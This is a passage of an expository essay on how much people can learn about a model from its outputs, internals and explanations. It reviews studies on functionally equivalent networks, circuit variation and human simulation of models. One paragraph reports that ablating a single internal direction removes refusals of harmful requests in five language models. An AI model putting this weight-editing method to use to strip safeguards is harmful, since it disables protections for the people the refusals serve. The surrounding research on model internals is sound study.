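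|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × income | 3 × debt | first − second − 10 | 100 and 96 | −6 |
| B | 2 × income + 3 × debt | 3 × debt | first − 2 × second − 10 | 196 and 96 | −6 |
| C | 2 × income − 3 × debt | 3 × debt | first − 10 | 4 and 96 | −6 |

The scores match for every applicant, not just this one. But the first unit tracks income alone in network A and a mixture of income and debt in B. In C, the output uses only the first unit. Infinitely many other networks give the same scores. If the first unit computes 2 × income + 3t × debt for any number t, and the output takes the first unit minus (1 + t) times the second, minus 10, the terms with t cancel.

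Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for two-layer linear networks. Such a network turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x, where W₁ is the matrix of weights into the hidden units and W₂ is the matrix of weights out of them. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse gives W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which is the same output because Q⁻¹Q cancels. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that solve a given task as well as possible. Among these solutions, they could choose weights that made a plot of the hidden values look like an elephant. They also simulated a network moving at random from one solution to another, and its weights and hidden values kept changing while its output stayed fixed.

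Nonlinear networks can also be changed internally in some ways without changing their output. For example, duplicating a hidden neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves the output the same. Braun and colleagues also retrained a network that classifies handwritten digits until its hidden values formed a picture of two elephants, while every label on the training set stayed the same. This is weaker evidence, because the labels could have changed on other images.

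The result proves that a network's outputs don't determine its internal values, but it doesn't settle how different two sets of internal values must be before they count as different mechanisms. One could reasonably object that networks A, B and C all compute the same sum using different internal values, and that this difference is too small to call a difference in reasons.

The two networks in *The price of knowing how a network computes* differ more deeply, in how their parts are connected. One is a chain in which each unit copies the unit before it, correctly about 70% of the time. An input reaches the output after two steps. The other is recurrent, meaning its connections form loops. Each of its four units reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on, again with some errors. One unit serves as both input and output. After two steps, the input still affects the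 output because it has reached it along three routes, while the starting state of each other unit has reached it along two and cancelled out.

In both networks, the output after two steps matches the input about 58% of the time, and nothing else about the starting state affects it, so input-output trials can't distinguish the networks. Recording one internal unit at the intermediate step can, because that unit usually copies the input in the chain but depends on three units together in the recurrent network. Even with a sensor that errs 10% of the time, this recording should give odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units takes about four trials.

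The networks' outputs match only at a delay of two steps. But the paper proves that for any delay, every recurrent network has a counterpart without loops that behaves identically at that delay.

### Trained networks with different circuits

In the same paper's next experiment, different mechanisms arose through training rather than being built by hand. The researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six-digit sequences of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. There are only 64 such sequences, so the networks give the same answers on every input of that length.

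The researchers tested which hidden units carried the answer by letting a network read the start of one sequence, then replacing some units' values with values from a different start. If the network continued as though it had read the other start, those units carried the information. A set of units passed if this worked more than 90% of the time. The smallest passing set had two units in 10 of the networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of parts that is enough to produce a behaviour.

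Language models show similar variation. The developers of Pythia-160m, a small language model, trained it ten times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. In one test, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". In one training run, a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, was enough to carry the answer. In another, the smallest sufficient set that a search found had five heads. The two runs were 99% and 97% accurate, so they gave the same answer to most prompts but not all.

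The mechanism can also change during training while accuracy barely changes, so someone monitoring only the answers could miss it. In one run, accuracy on these sentences stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 until the end at step 143,000. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

### Looking inside may not give one answer either

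Circuits of different sizes can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five Pythia models for the circuits that copy a word from earlier in a text. They varied only how common the words were and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different connections, which looked like evidence of specialised mechanisms.

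Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of shared connections was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with equally common words returned different circuits. The model seems to contain redundant routes, and the circuits probably differ because the search method has to keep some routes and discard others. When the researchers trained small networks to use two different methods, the same procedure detected the difference.

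Smaller networks allow a more exhaustive test. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who listed every candidate explanation of networks trained on simple logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internals. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

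These results make the Pythia-160m comparison harder to interpret. The researchers tested all 144 heads individually, which established that no single head is enough in the five-head run. But the five heads together might do what one head does in the other run, in which case the algorithm could be the same. Internal tests can also be wrong when they use too little data. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes*, when claims about circuits were false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts led to accepting them 38% of the time.

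Still, one internal recording distinguished the chain from the recurrent network, which no number of input-output trials could do. Internal evidence often leaves several explanations that fit, however, and choosing among them takes further experiments or a decision about how much detail matters.

### When the difference matters to a user

If two programs would approve and refuse exactly the same people, a loan applicant could reasonably say that it doesn't matter how each one decides, because the bank's answer would be the same with either.

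How a model reaches its labels doesn't matter to somebody who knows its decision function on all the inputs that will ever come up and cares only about the labels. For example, anyone who needs to know whether six digits contain an odd number of ones can use any of the 30 recurrent networks. But most real models have far too many possible inputs for anyone to know the whole function.

When people have seen a model's labels for only some inputs, knowing how it produces them helps predict its labels for the rest. For example, a hospital that learns that an X-ray network responds to side markers can expect problems if its own markers look different, even before testing the network on any patients. It could not have predicted these problems from the labels at the original hospitals alone.

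New conditions can also affect the model itself. Braun and colleagues added random noise to the weights of networks that computed exactly the same function. Error rose faster in networks with rescaled, extra or duplicated neurons than in the original networks. Two networks that compute the same function may therefore behave differently after someone rounds their weights to save memory.

Other questions are directly about causes. For example, a developer may want to know how easily someone could stop a language model from refusing harmful requests. *The price of knowing how a network computes* describes tests on five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. After the researchers removed one direction, a pattern in the models' internal activity, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless ones.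 The original refusal rates did not show that refusal depended so heavily on a single direction. Anyone who can download and edit a model's weights could exploit this dependence.

Internal organisation also matters in some theories of consciousness. Under integrated information theory, which is heavily contested, the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none, although their outputs match.

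The reason for a label can matter even when the labels for all the relevant people are known. Suppose everyone in postcode 4100 had a large debt and nobody in postcode 4200 did. The debt rule and the postcode rule would refuse the same residents. A regulator that bans lending decisions based on postcode would still need to know which rule the bank uses, and would have to inspect the program or submit an invented applicant to find out.

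## What do people learn about a model by watching its labels?

If a rule depends only on three yes-or-no answers, there are only eight possible kinds of applicant, so seeing the label for each is enough to determine the rule. People learn some of these rules within minutes, but many never master the others, even after seeing every kind of applicant 30 times.

### Which rules people pick up

In 1961, the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three features with two values each, such as colour, size and shape. A participant saw one object at a time, guessed its group and then learned the right answer. A loan officer who watches the labels predicted by a bank's model is in a similar position, with the model in place of the experimenter's rule.

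There are 70 ways to divide eight objects into two groups of four, but they have only six different structures, as Houser (2024) explains in *A boundedly rational model for category learning*. Sorting by colour and sorting by size, for example, have the same structure. Here are the six structures as rules for a bank that asks about a job, a home and savings.

| Rule | The bank approves applicants who | Usual difficulty |
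|---|---|---|
| 1 | own a home | easiest |
| 2 | have a job or a home, but not both | second easiest |
| 3 | own a home (if they have savings) or have a job (if they have no savings) | middle |
| 4 | have at least two of the three | middle |
| 5 | have a job but not both other things, or both other things but no job | middle |
| 6 | have exactly one of the three, or all three | hardest |

Each of the six rules approves four profiles and refuses four, so anyone who memorised the eight answers would find all the rules equally hard. People find some harder than others, which suggests that they look for a rule. According to one theory that Houser describes, they try simple rules first, then more complicated ones if those fail. Researchers have found roughly the same order of difficulty many times.

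*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* compares error rates from a 1994 laboratory study with those of 228 people recruited online. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. After 15 blocks of 16 trials, the laboratory participants were wrong less than 10% of the time on every rule except rule 6. The online participants got below 10% on rule 1 by the second block, but their error rates on the other five rules levelled off near 20%. The researchers varied pay on two of the rules, and higher pay made no significant difference. Some participants' comments suggested they thought the rule changed between blocks.

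Feldman later tested a wider range of rules, using pictures of invented amoebas that differed in features such as the shape and size of their nuclei. *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000) reports that the difficulty of a rule was related to its logical complexity, roughly the length of the shortest formula that expresses it. Rule 1 takes one mention of a feature, rule 2 takes four (a job and no home, or a home and no job), and rule 6 takes ten. Formula length doesn't fully explain difficulty, though, because rule 3 also takes four mentions and people usually find it harder than rule 2.

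Difficulty also depends on how people perceive the cases. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, gave 288 people the same six problems using features that are hard to attend to separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. Rule 2 then became harder than rules 3, 4 and 5.

Learning a rule is much easier in these experiments than in a loan office, because the same eight cases recur, only three features matter, and the rule never changes. A preference for simple rules can also mislead people. If a bank uses rule 4, an officer who believes that the bank lends to home owners will predict six of the eight profiles correctly, and may see no reason to give up the belief.

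### Testing understanding by prediction

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two such tests in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For the refused applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 32, a counterfactual test might ask what the bank would do if the debt were 28.

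Both tests measure knowledge of the decision function and not of the mechanism.

Simulation tests are easy to get wrong. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes several problems with earlier versions, the most serious of which is leakage. Forward simulation, as originally proposed, gives people an explanation along with the input, and many explanations reveal the output. For example, if an officer has to predict the bank's decision on an applicant and the explanation is "debt too high for this income", the officer will answer "refuse" without having learned how much debt is too high. Hase and Bansal note that LIME, a popular explanation method, even includes the model's predicted probability. Three earlier studies had tested people on the same cases the explanations described.

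To keep explanations from giving away the labels people must predict, researchers can explain some cases and test people on others. This leakage is less of a problem in counterfactual simulation, because the explanation is about the original input, whose label the person already knows.

A test of explanations also needs a baseline without them. If people who have read explanations correctly predict 70% of a model's labels, the explanations may not have helped, because people who saw only the inputs and outputs might also have reached 70%. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had included this comparison.

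People can also predict many of a model's labels by working out the correct answers themselves. Hase and Bansal's model for judging whether film reviews are positive is right 81% of the time, so a reader who judged every review correctly would predict 81% of its labels while knowing nothing about the model. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces that reader's score to 50%. For the counterfactual test, they chose alterations that changed the model's label half the time, because otherwise people could do well by always answering "no change".

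### Sixteen examples, with and without explanations

Hase and Bansal's experiment used two neural networks. One classified film reviews, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 usable responses.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and the correct labels. They then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases without looking back at the examples. Afterward, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output for altered inputs, first without an explanation of its output for the original input, and then with one.

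The first row of the table gives accuracy before any explanation, and the other rows give the change in percentage points afterwards. The researchers grouped the same responses by type of data and again by type of test.

| What participants saw | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (accuracy) | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
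| LIME: estimated weights for a few features | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor: a condition that nearly guarantees the label | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype: the most similar stored example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary: edits that would change the label | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite of all four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's on income records and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to pass the usual threshold by luck. The estimates are also imprecise, with margins of 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other explanations may have helped too. Even the significant gains may not be due entirely to the explanations, because participants had a second look at the same material and no group had a second look without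 explanations.

The first row is more relevant to what people learn from labels. People who had seen outputs but no explanations correctly predicted the model's output 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they had also seen the correct labels, so the result doesn't show what people learn from predicted labels alone. The study also didn't measure how well they would have done before seeing any outputs. Most people could guess that a program trained on film reviews will respond to words like "funny", and that it might misread a sarcastic review full of praise. Some of the 13 to 21 points above chance probably came from such guesses rather than from watching the model.

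Predicting a model's label can be hard even with an explanation. In one counterfactual question, the original review began "A bittersweet film, simple in form", and the model rated it positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted this after seeing an Anchor explanation, which gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive label but did not cover reviews without it.

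Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings didn't reliably predict whether a participant got the question right. For film reviews, the change in accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5 was between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People's impression that an explanation has helped is therefore poor evidence that they can predict the model.

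### Watching a model while editing its inputs

Sixteen fixed examples give people little information about a model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let participants change the inputs and see how the model responded. Attackers who copy neural networks can also do this, which is their main advantage over a loan officer.

The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model that adds up a weight for each word and was 87.8% accurate. The other was based on BERT, a neural language model, and was 89.8% accurate. The researchers chose this task partly because people are bad at it and so have few preconceptions about how a model would do it.

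Each of the 173 participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they guessed the model's label and then saw the answer. They had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident or changed its label, without changing the experience the review described. The label and the model's confidence updated as they typed. Participants averaged 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts. Some groups also saw highlighted words or other explanations during training, while the control groups saw only the outputs.

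Afterward, the control groups correctly predicted 53.1% of the linear model's labels and 57.1% of the BERT model's. No explanation significantly improved people's predictions for either model. The best group, which saw word weights from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT, reached 60.5%.

Even the few points above 50% may not reflect any knowledge of the models. Arora and colleagues put people's accuracy in spotting fake reviews at about 60%. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, the BERT model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will give the same label when both are right (54% of reviews) or both are wrong (4%). Someone who ignored the model and just judged each review would match it 58% of the time, about as often as the control group did.

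The accuracy figures cover all 30 guesses, including those made before participants had seen much of the model, so they may hide some late improvement. Still, people couldn't predict the linear model, even though researchers often call this kind of model interpretable. Its rule is simple in form, but it contains a separate weight for every word in its vocabulary. Each edit tests only a word or two, and a person would have to remember the results and add them up for the next review.

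Participants learned more when the goal was narrower than predicting the label. Arora and colleagues also measured how far people could lower the model's confidence on the test reviews, where nobody saw explanations. For the BERT model, the control group changed the model's label on 12.4% of reviews. Another group, which had seen the imitating model's word weights during training and the 20 words it associated most strongly with each label, changed the label on 31.6% of reviews, despite being no better at predicting it. People can change a label if they know a few words that push the model one way, but predicting a label requires some idea of how all the words combine.

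In the same test, LIME and integrated gradients, which only highlighted important words in each review, gave no advantage over the outputs alone. People apparently couldn't learn enough about how the model behaved from separate highlights, at least within 20 reviews, whereas the word list described its behaviour across reviews.

### Seeing the formula

If people can't work out a model's rule from its outputs, showing them the rule might help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with about 3,800 people. The model predicted New York apartment prices, so participants saw a number instead of a label, which gave them more information about the rule.

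One version of the model used only two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments in the experiment. Some participants could see how the formula produced each prediction, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone first looked at ten apartments with the model's prediction and the actual price. They then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

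Participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best, but those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst of the four groups, worse than people who had seen only the model's outputs. The researchers made this comparison after looking at the data, but the result appeared in both of the first two experiments. This suggests that a formula helps only if people can do the calculation in their heads.

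Being able to predict the model didn't help people notice its mistakes. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the formula's price, bringing it to about $1.5 million, which is far too high for an apartment like this. In the first two experiments, every group with a model gave higher estimates than people without one. Those who had seen a formula stayed closer to the model's mistaken price than those who had seen a black box.

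The researchers suggest two reasons. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. And those who could predict the model's output had just entered a high figure for it, which may have influenced their own estimate. People with the black box tended to assume that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low a figure for its output. This mistake may have led them to a better estimate of the price.

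Two further experiments support at least the first explanation. When people estimated all the prices before seeing any model, seeing the formula no longer affected how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the last experiment, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but people who saw the formula still corrected the model less. The difference disappeared when a message warned participants about the unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

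A loan officer busy calculating an applicant's score could likewise miss a sign in the file that the debt figure is a typo.

### Learning about the subject

People who work with a model may learn about the subject even if they learn nothing about the model. For example, a loan officer might gradually get better at telling who will repay. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether this happens with questions about food. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre.

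Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants saw three different questions about each fact. The first tested what they already knew, the second came with help from a simulated AI or with one of two kinds of ordinary feedback, and the third tested what they had learned. The learning score is the share of the possible improvement a person achieved. Someone who goes from 40% right to 60% right gains 20 of the 60 points available, a score of 0.33.

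| Help from the AI on the second question | Learning with AI help | Learning with "right or wrong" feedback | Learning with feedback and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation, after the person's own answer | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers at the time. But people who received a recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. People learned significantly more when the AI gave the fact about avocados and left them to work out which meal it favoured. A repeat of this experiment had the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people had to think about the explanation when it was the only help they got, but could skip it when the AI also gave the answer.

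These scores measure knowledge of nutrition, which is part of the true rule, rather than knowledge of the AI. Participants could have learned every fact about food without being able to say when the AI would make a mistake. The AI never made one, although the instructions said it sometimes would.

The study also had no group that saw only a recommendation, so it doesn't directly test label-only assistance. People seem unlikely to learn more from a recommendation alone than from the same recommendation with a relevant fact, but they might think harder about the meals without an explanation to rely on.

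### Learning where a model fails

Whether an officer should follow a label depends on whether it is right, so knowing where the model makes mistakes may be more useful than knowing which labels it gives. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues defined the error boundary, a function that marks the model's output h(x) for each input x as true or false. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) quotes their notation for it, f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}.

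A person can learn nothing about this function from labels alone unless they already know something about the right answers. For example, a bank might serve two towns with identical applicants. Everyone it refuses would have defaulted in one town and repaid in the other, but an officer who sees only the labels would see the same thing in both.

If the officer is also told whether each label was correct, and there are only two possible labels, the officer can work out the correct one each time. The officer can then learn about the true rule as well as the model's decision function, and start to notice where they differ.

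Feedback is often incomplete, however. The bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the officer can find out which approvals tend to go wrong but may never discover a group of people the bank refuses by mistake. A good model also makes few errors. If 5% of labels are wrong, a hundred outcomes contain about five errors, too few to show much of a pattern.

People use feedback to adjust how much they trust a model. *Learning to Trust* (2026) examines how people adjust to AIs whose stated confidence is too high, too low or otherwise misleading. It describes their behaviour with learning rates, where a rate of 0.5 means that a person closes half the gap between what they expected and what happened. With an underconfident AI, the estimated rate for general trust was 0.51 after a correct answer but 0.14 after an error. This makes sense, because people learn that the AI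 is better than it sounds when it sounds unsure but answers correctly. With an overconfident AI, the most informative event was a high-confidence error.

These participants could learn how to read the AI's confidence because they saw both its confidence and the outcomes. Someone who is shown only the labels sees neither. If they were also shown the outcomes, they could at least learn how often the labels are right, and perhaps on which kinds of case.

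Without systematic feedback, people may generalise badly from what they have seen a model do. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, give the example of people who see a language model write poems and answer intricate questions, and so assume it won't get simple arithmetic wrong. A person who can do the first two can usually do simple arithmetic too, but the same needn't be true of a model.

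Telling people where a model fails, rather than letting them find out, works only if the errors fall into groups that people can recognise. Stringham and colleagues use two measures of whether a group is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall into the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the model gets a third of the group wrong.

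They applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each requires. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, five skills had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it covered 11.2% of the errors. The rest of GPT-4o's errors were on skills where it was usually right, so a warning about any of those skills would mostly have steered people away from correct answers. Sorting the problems differently might reveal better patterns, but these figures suggest that a model's remaining errors can become harder to describe as it improves.

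Stringham and colleagues also tested whether people can use such warnings. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, saw 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each one. They then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large. No comparison group judged the questions twice without the descriptions, so part of the improvement could have come from practice.

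The results varied widely by subject. On questions about global facts, participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87%. On moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, and on machine learning from 50% to 8%. People given a general warning have to judge whether it applies to each case, and the researchers found that participants had apparently matched the moral and machine learning questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply.

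Knowing where a model fails doesn't always lead to better answers. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, lessons about where a language model fails didn't make people more accurate when they answered questions with its help. Stringham and colleagues suggest that a person may correctly distrust the model on a question but have no better answer.

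## What does theory say an explanation can add to a label?

Explanations helped people in some experiments and made no difference in others. This is partly because an explanation computed from a model can carry information only about certain things. Researchers have worked out these limits with two approaches, causal diagrams and decision theory.

### Three functions and a person's version of each

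In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen and colleagues use f for the true rule, g for the decision function and z for the model error. An input X has a correct label Y and a predicted label Ŷ, and z equals 1 if the two labels differ.

A person's own versions of these functions, written fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ, are their guesses about the correct label, the model's label and whether the model is wrong. The guesses come from H, the person's possibly mistaken intuitions about the task, such as the belief that older people are less likely to reoffend. Chen and colleagues measure understanding by how often the guesses match the real values.

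In Chen and colleagues' diagrams, arrows mark what influences what. Without further assumptions, nothing connects the person's guesses to the model. They add a connection with an operator called "show". Applying show(Ŷ) means that the person sees the predicted label, so their guess about the model's label is always right and nothing else influences it. Applying show(Y) means that the person knows the correct answer, as in emulation tasks such as topic classification. Applying either, both or neither gives four situations.

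| | Predicted label hidden | Predicted label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation: the person knows the correct label | Must guess the model's label and whether it is wrong | Knows all three |
| Discovery: the person doesn't know the correct label | Must guess all three | Must guess the correct label and whether the model is wrong |

A loan officer who sees a predicted label is in the bottom right cell. With only two labels, the officer's two guesses amount to one, because deciding that "refuse" is wrong means choosing "approve". The officer might first decide that the label looks wrong and then reverse it, or first form their own view and then notice that the label differs. Both orders lead to the same final decision, so when people decide better with a model's help, their decisions alone don't show whether they knew when to trust it.

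### When the label is hidden

According to Theorem 1, an explanation computed from g alone can help a person guess the predicted label when they can't see it. Without an explanation, the person's guess and the model's label have only the input in common. The explanation adds another link between them because it depends on g. The theorem describes what is possible for someone who uses information rationally, and doesn't guarantee that real people will benefit.

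Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested a similar situation with 200 people, who predicted how a simulated AI would classify a wavy line. Each line contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random position, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked the position but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so people still had to look at the line. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

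People whose heatmaps marked exactly the right region predicted 69.0% of the labels correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5% when 85% of the marked area was right, 54.4% at 70%, and 52.5% at 55%. So people can learn about a decision function from accurate explanations, as Theorem 1 allows. But many people with perfect heatmaps scored close to 50%, and only 14 of those 51 participants could name the pattern the AI used.

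### When the label is shown

By Theorem 2, when people can see the predicted label, an explanation computed only from g can't improve their guesses about the correct label or the model's error unless they know something about the task. In an emulation task, people already know both. In a discovery task, the explanation depends only on g and X, so once those are fixed it can't vary with the correct label. A person who knows nothing about the task can do no better than follow every predicted label. Complementary performance, in which a person and a model together beat either alone, is therefore impossible in discovery tasks without some human knowledge.

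Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string with "sports", which is knowledge of g. But the alien can't tell whether the string is a good reason for the label. If the model highlighted "Tuesday" instead, a human reader would become suspicious, but the alien wouldn't.

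People can use an explanation to check whether the model relied on relevant information and whether that information moved the prediction in the right direction. For example, they might distrust a prediction of reoffending that relies on race, or one in which more education raises the risk. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants who thought aloud also drew on intuitions about the AI's limitations.

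An explanation might even teach people something new about the task. One classifier treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review. All the hotels were in Chicago, and a reader could work out from the explanation that people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details more specific than the city, such as the street.

Chen and colleagues define intuition so broadly that almost anything that helps a person catch a mistake counts as knowledge of the task, which makes Theorem 2 nearly true by definition. The theorem is still useful because it requires the designer of an explanation to specify what knowledge the explanation relies on.

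Designers can also avoid the limit by including facts about f or z in the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest telling people, for example, that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. Even the alien could use such facts. Suppose there are two topics, and the label is right 90% of the time when the model highlights "basketball" but only 40% of the time when it highlights "court". If the alien follows the label in the first case and reverses it in the second, it will be right 60% of the time in the second case, and so more accurate than the model overall, without knowing what either word means. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because somebody had to compare the labels with correct answers to get the percentages.

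### Learning over many cases

Both theorems cover a single case. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues extend their diagrams to a series of cases, where each label can change the intuitions a person brings to the next case. A developer debugging a topic classifier knows the right answers, so the labels gradually reveal both the decision function and its errors. A judge who sees predictions of reoffending doesn't know the right answers, so the judge can learn about g from the labels, but nothing about f or z beyond g. Chen and colleagues conclude that showing labels is of limited use.

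The limit can still be quite high. An officer who learned the whole rule of a model that is right 80% of the time could match it without seeing its predictions, but couldn't reach 81% this way. People who tried to learn a model's rule from its outputs, as in the experiment with hotel reviews, have mostly fallen far short of this limit.

### What an ideal decision-maker gains

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) find a limit that looks stricter. They treat an explanation as a signal (information someone receives before making a decision) and calculate how much it would help the best possible decision-maker.

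A decision problem in their framework has a set of actions, a set of possible states of the world, and a utility for each combination of the two. The ideal agent doesn't know the true state, but does know exactly how likely each signal is to occur with each state. After seeing a signal, the agent updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. If R(V) is the agent's average utility with signal V, and R(∅) is the average with no signal, the value of the information is

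Δ = R(V) − R(∅)

Suppose a right decision on a loan is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Half the applicants have low debts, and 80% of them would repay. The other half have high debts, and 20% would repay. Without seeing any files, an ideal officer is right half the time, so R(∅) is 0.5. An officer who sees each applicant's debt approves the first group, refuses the second, and is right 80% of the time, for an average of 0.8. The value of seeing the debt is therefore 0.3.

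Now the bank adds a model that refuses everyone with high debts and gives the explanation "debt too high". The ideal officer was already refusing these applicants, so the average stays at 0.8. This is an example of Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1. If an ideal agent has the features and the predicted label, an explanation computed from them adds nothing:

R(features, label, explanation) = R(features, label)

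The agent could have computed the explanation itself. The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a signal computed from another signal can't be worth more than the original in any decision problem.

By the same argument, the predicted label adds nothing either if the agent can see everything the model uses, as the loan example also shows. So Proposition 1 isn't an objection to explanations in particular. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people explanations is assuming that those people fall short of the ideal.

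This leads to three measures of what an explanation might achieve:

- **Theoretic value:** the gain to an ideal agent from seeing the features, compared with seeing nothing. It is the same for every explanation, because it measures how much there is to gain from using the features well. In an example about whether to order a biopsy, based on hospital data, it was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the average utility without any signal.
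- **Human-complementary value:** the gain that remains once the ideal agent already has the person's unaided decisions.
- **Behavioural value:** how much the explanation changes the average utility of real people's decisions.

Guo and colleagues apply these measures to earlier experiments with people and to an audit that uses a model's internal features.

### Why the results are compatible

An explanation can improve understanding, as Theorem 1 states, and still be worthless to an ideal agent, because the two results concern different unknowns. In the loan example, the agent already knows which labels go with which features and wants to know whether the applicant will repay. The person in Theorem 1 doesn't know g and wants to learn about it.

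Suppose an officer knows that the bank uses one of two rules and thinks they are equally likely. One refuses anyone with a debt over 30, and the other refuses anyone with an income under 60. Both rules refuse an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 32, so the label gives the officer 0 bits of information about which rule the bank uses. The explanation "debt over the limit" gives 1 bit, which is enough to identify the rule. If the officer already knew how income and debt relate to repayment, the explanation would add no information about whether this applicant will repay.

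Guo and colleagues' framework can also cover uncertainty about the model. In one of their examples, a researcher audits a language model to find out whether its training data contained a bias. The unknown state is the model itself. Two models might give the same answer to the same prompt but have different internals, so the researcher couldn't compute an explanation of the internals from the prompt and the answer. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't apply, and the explanation can be valuable even to an ideal agent.

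### Why real people can gain more

According to standard information theory, an encrypted message contains the same information as the original, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decode it. For everybody else, the encrypted version is useless. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that reflects this difference. It measures how much a piece of information improves the best prediction an observer can make with a given set of methods. If the observer can use every possible method, the measure matches the standard one. If the set is restricted, computation can create usable information.

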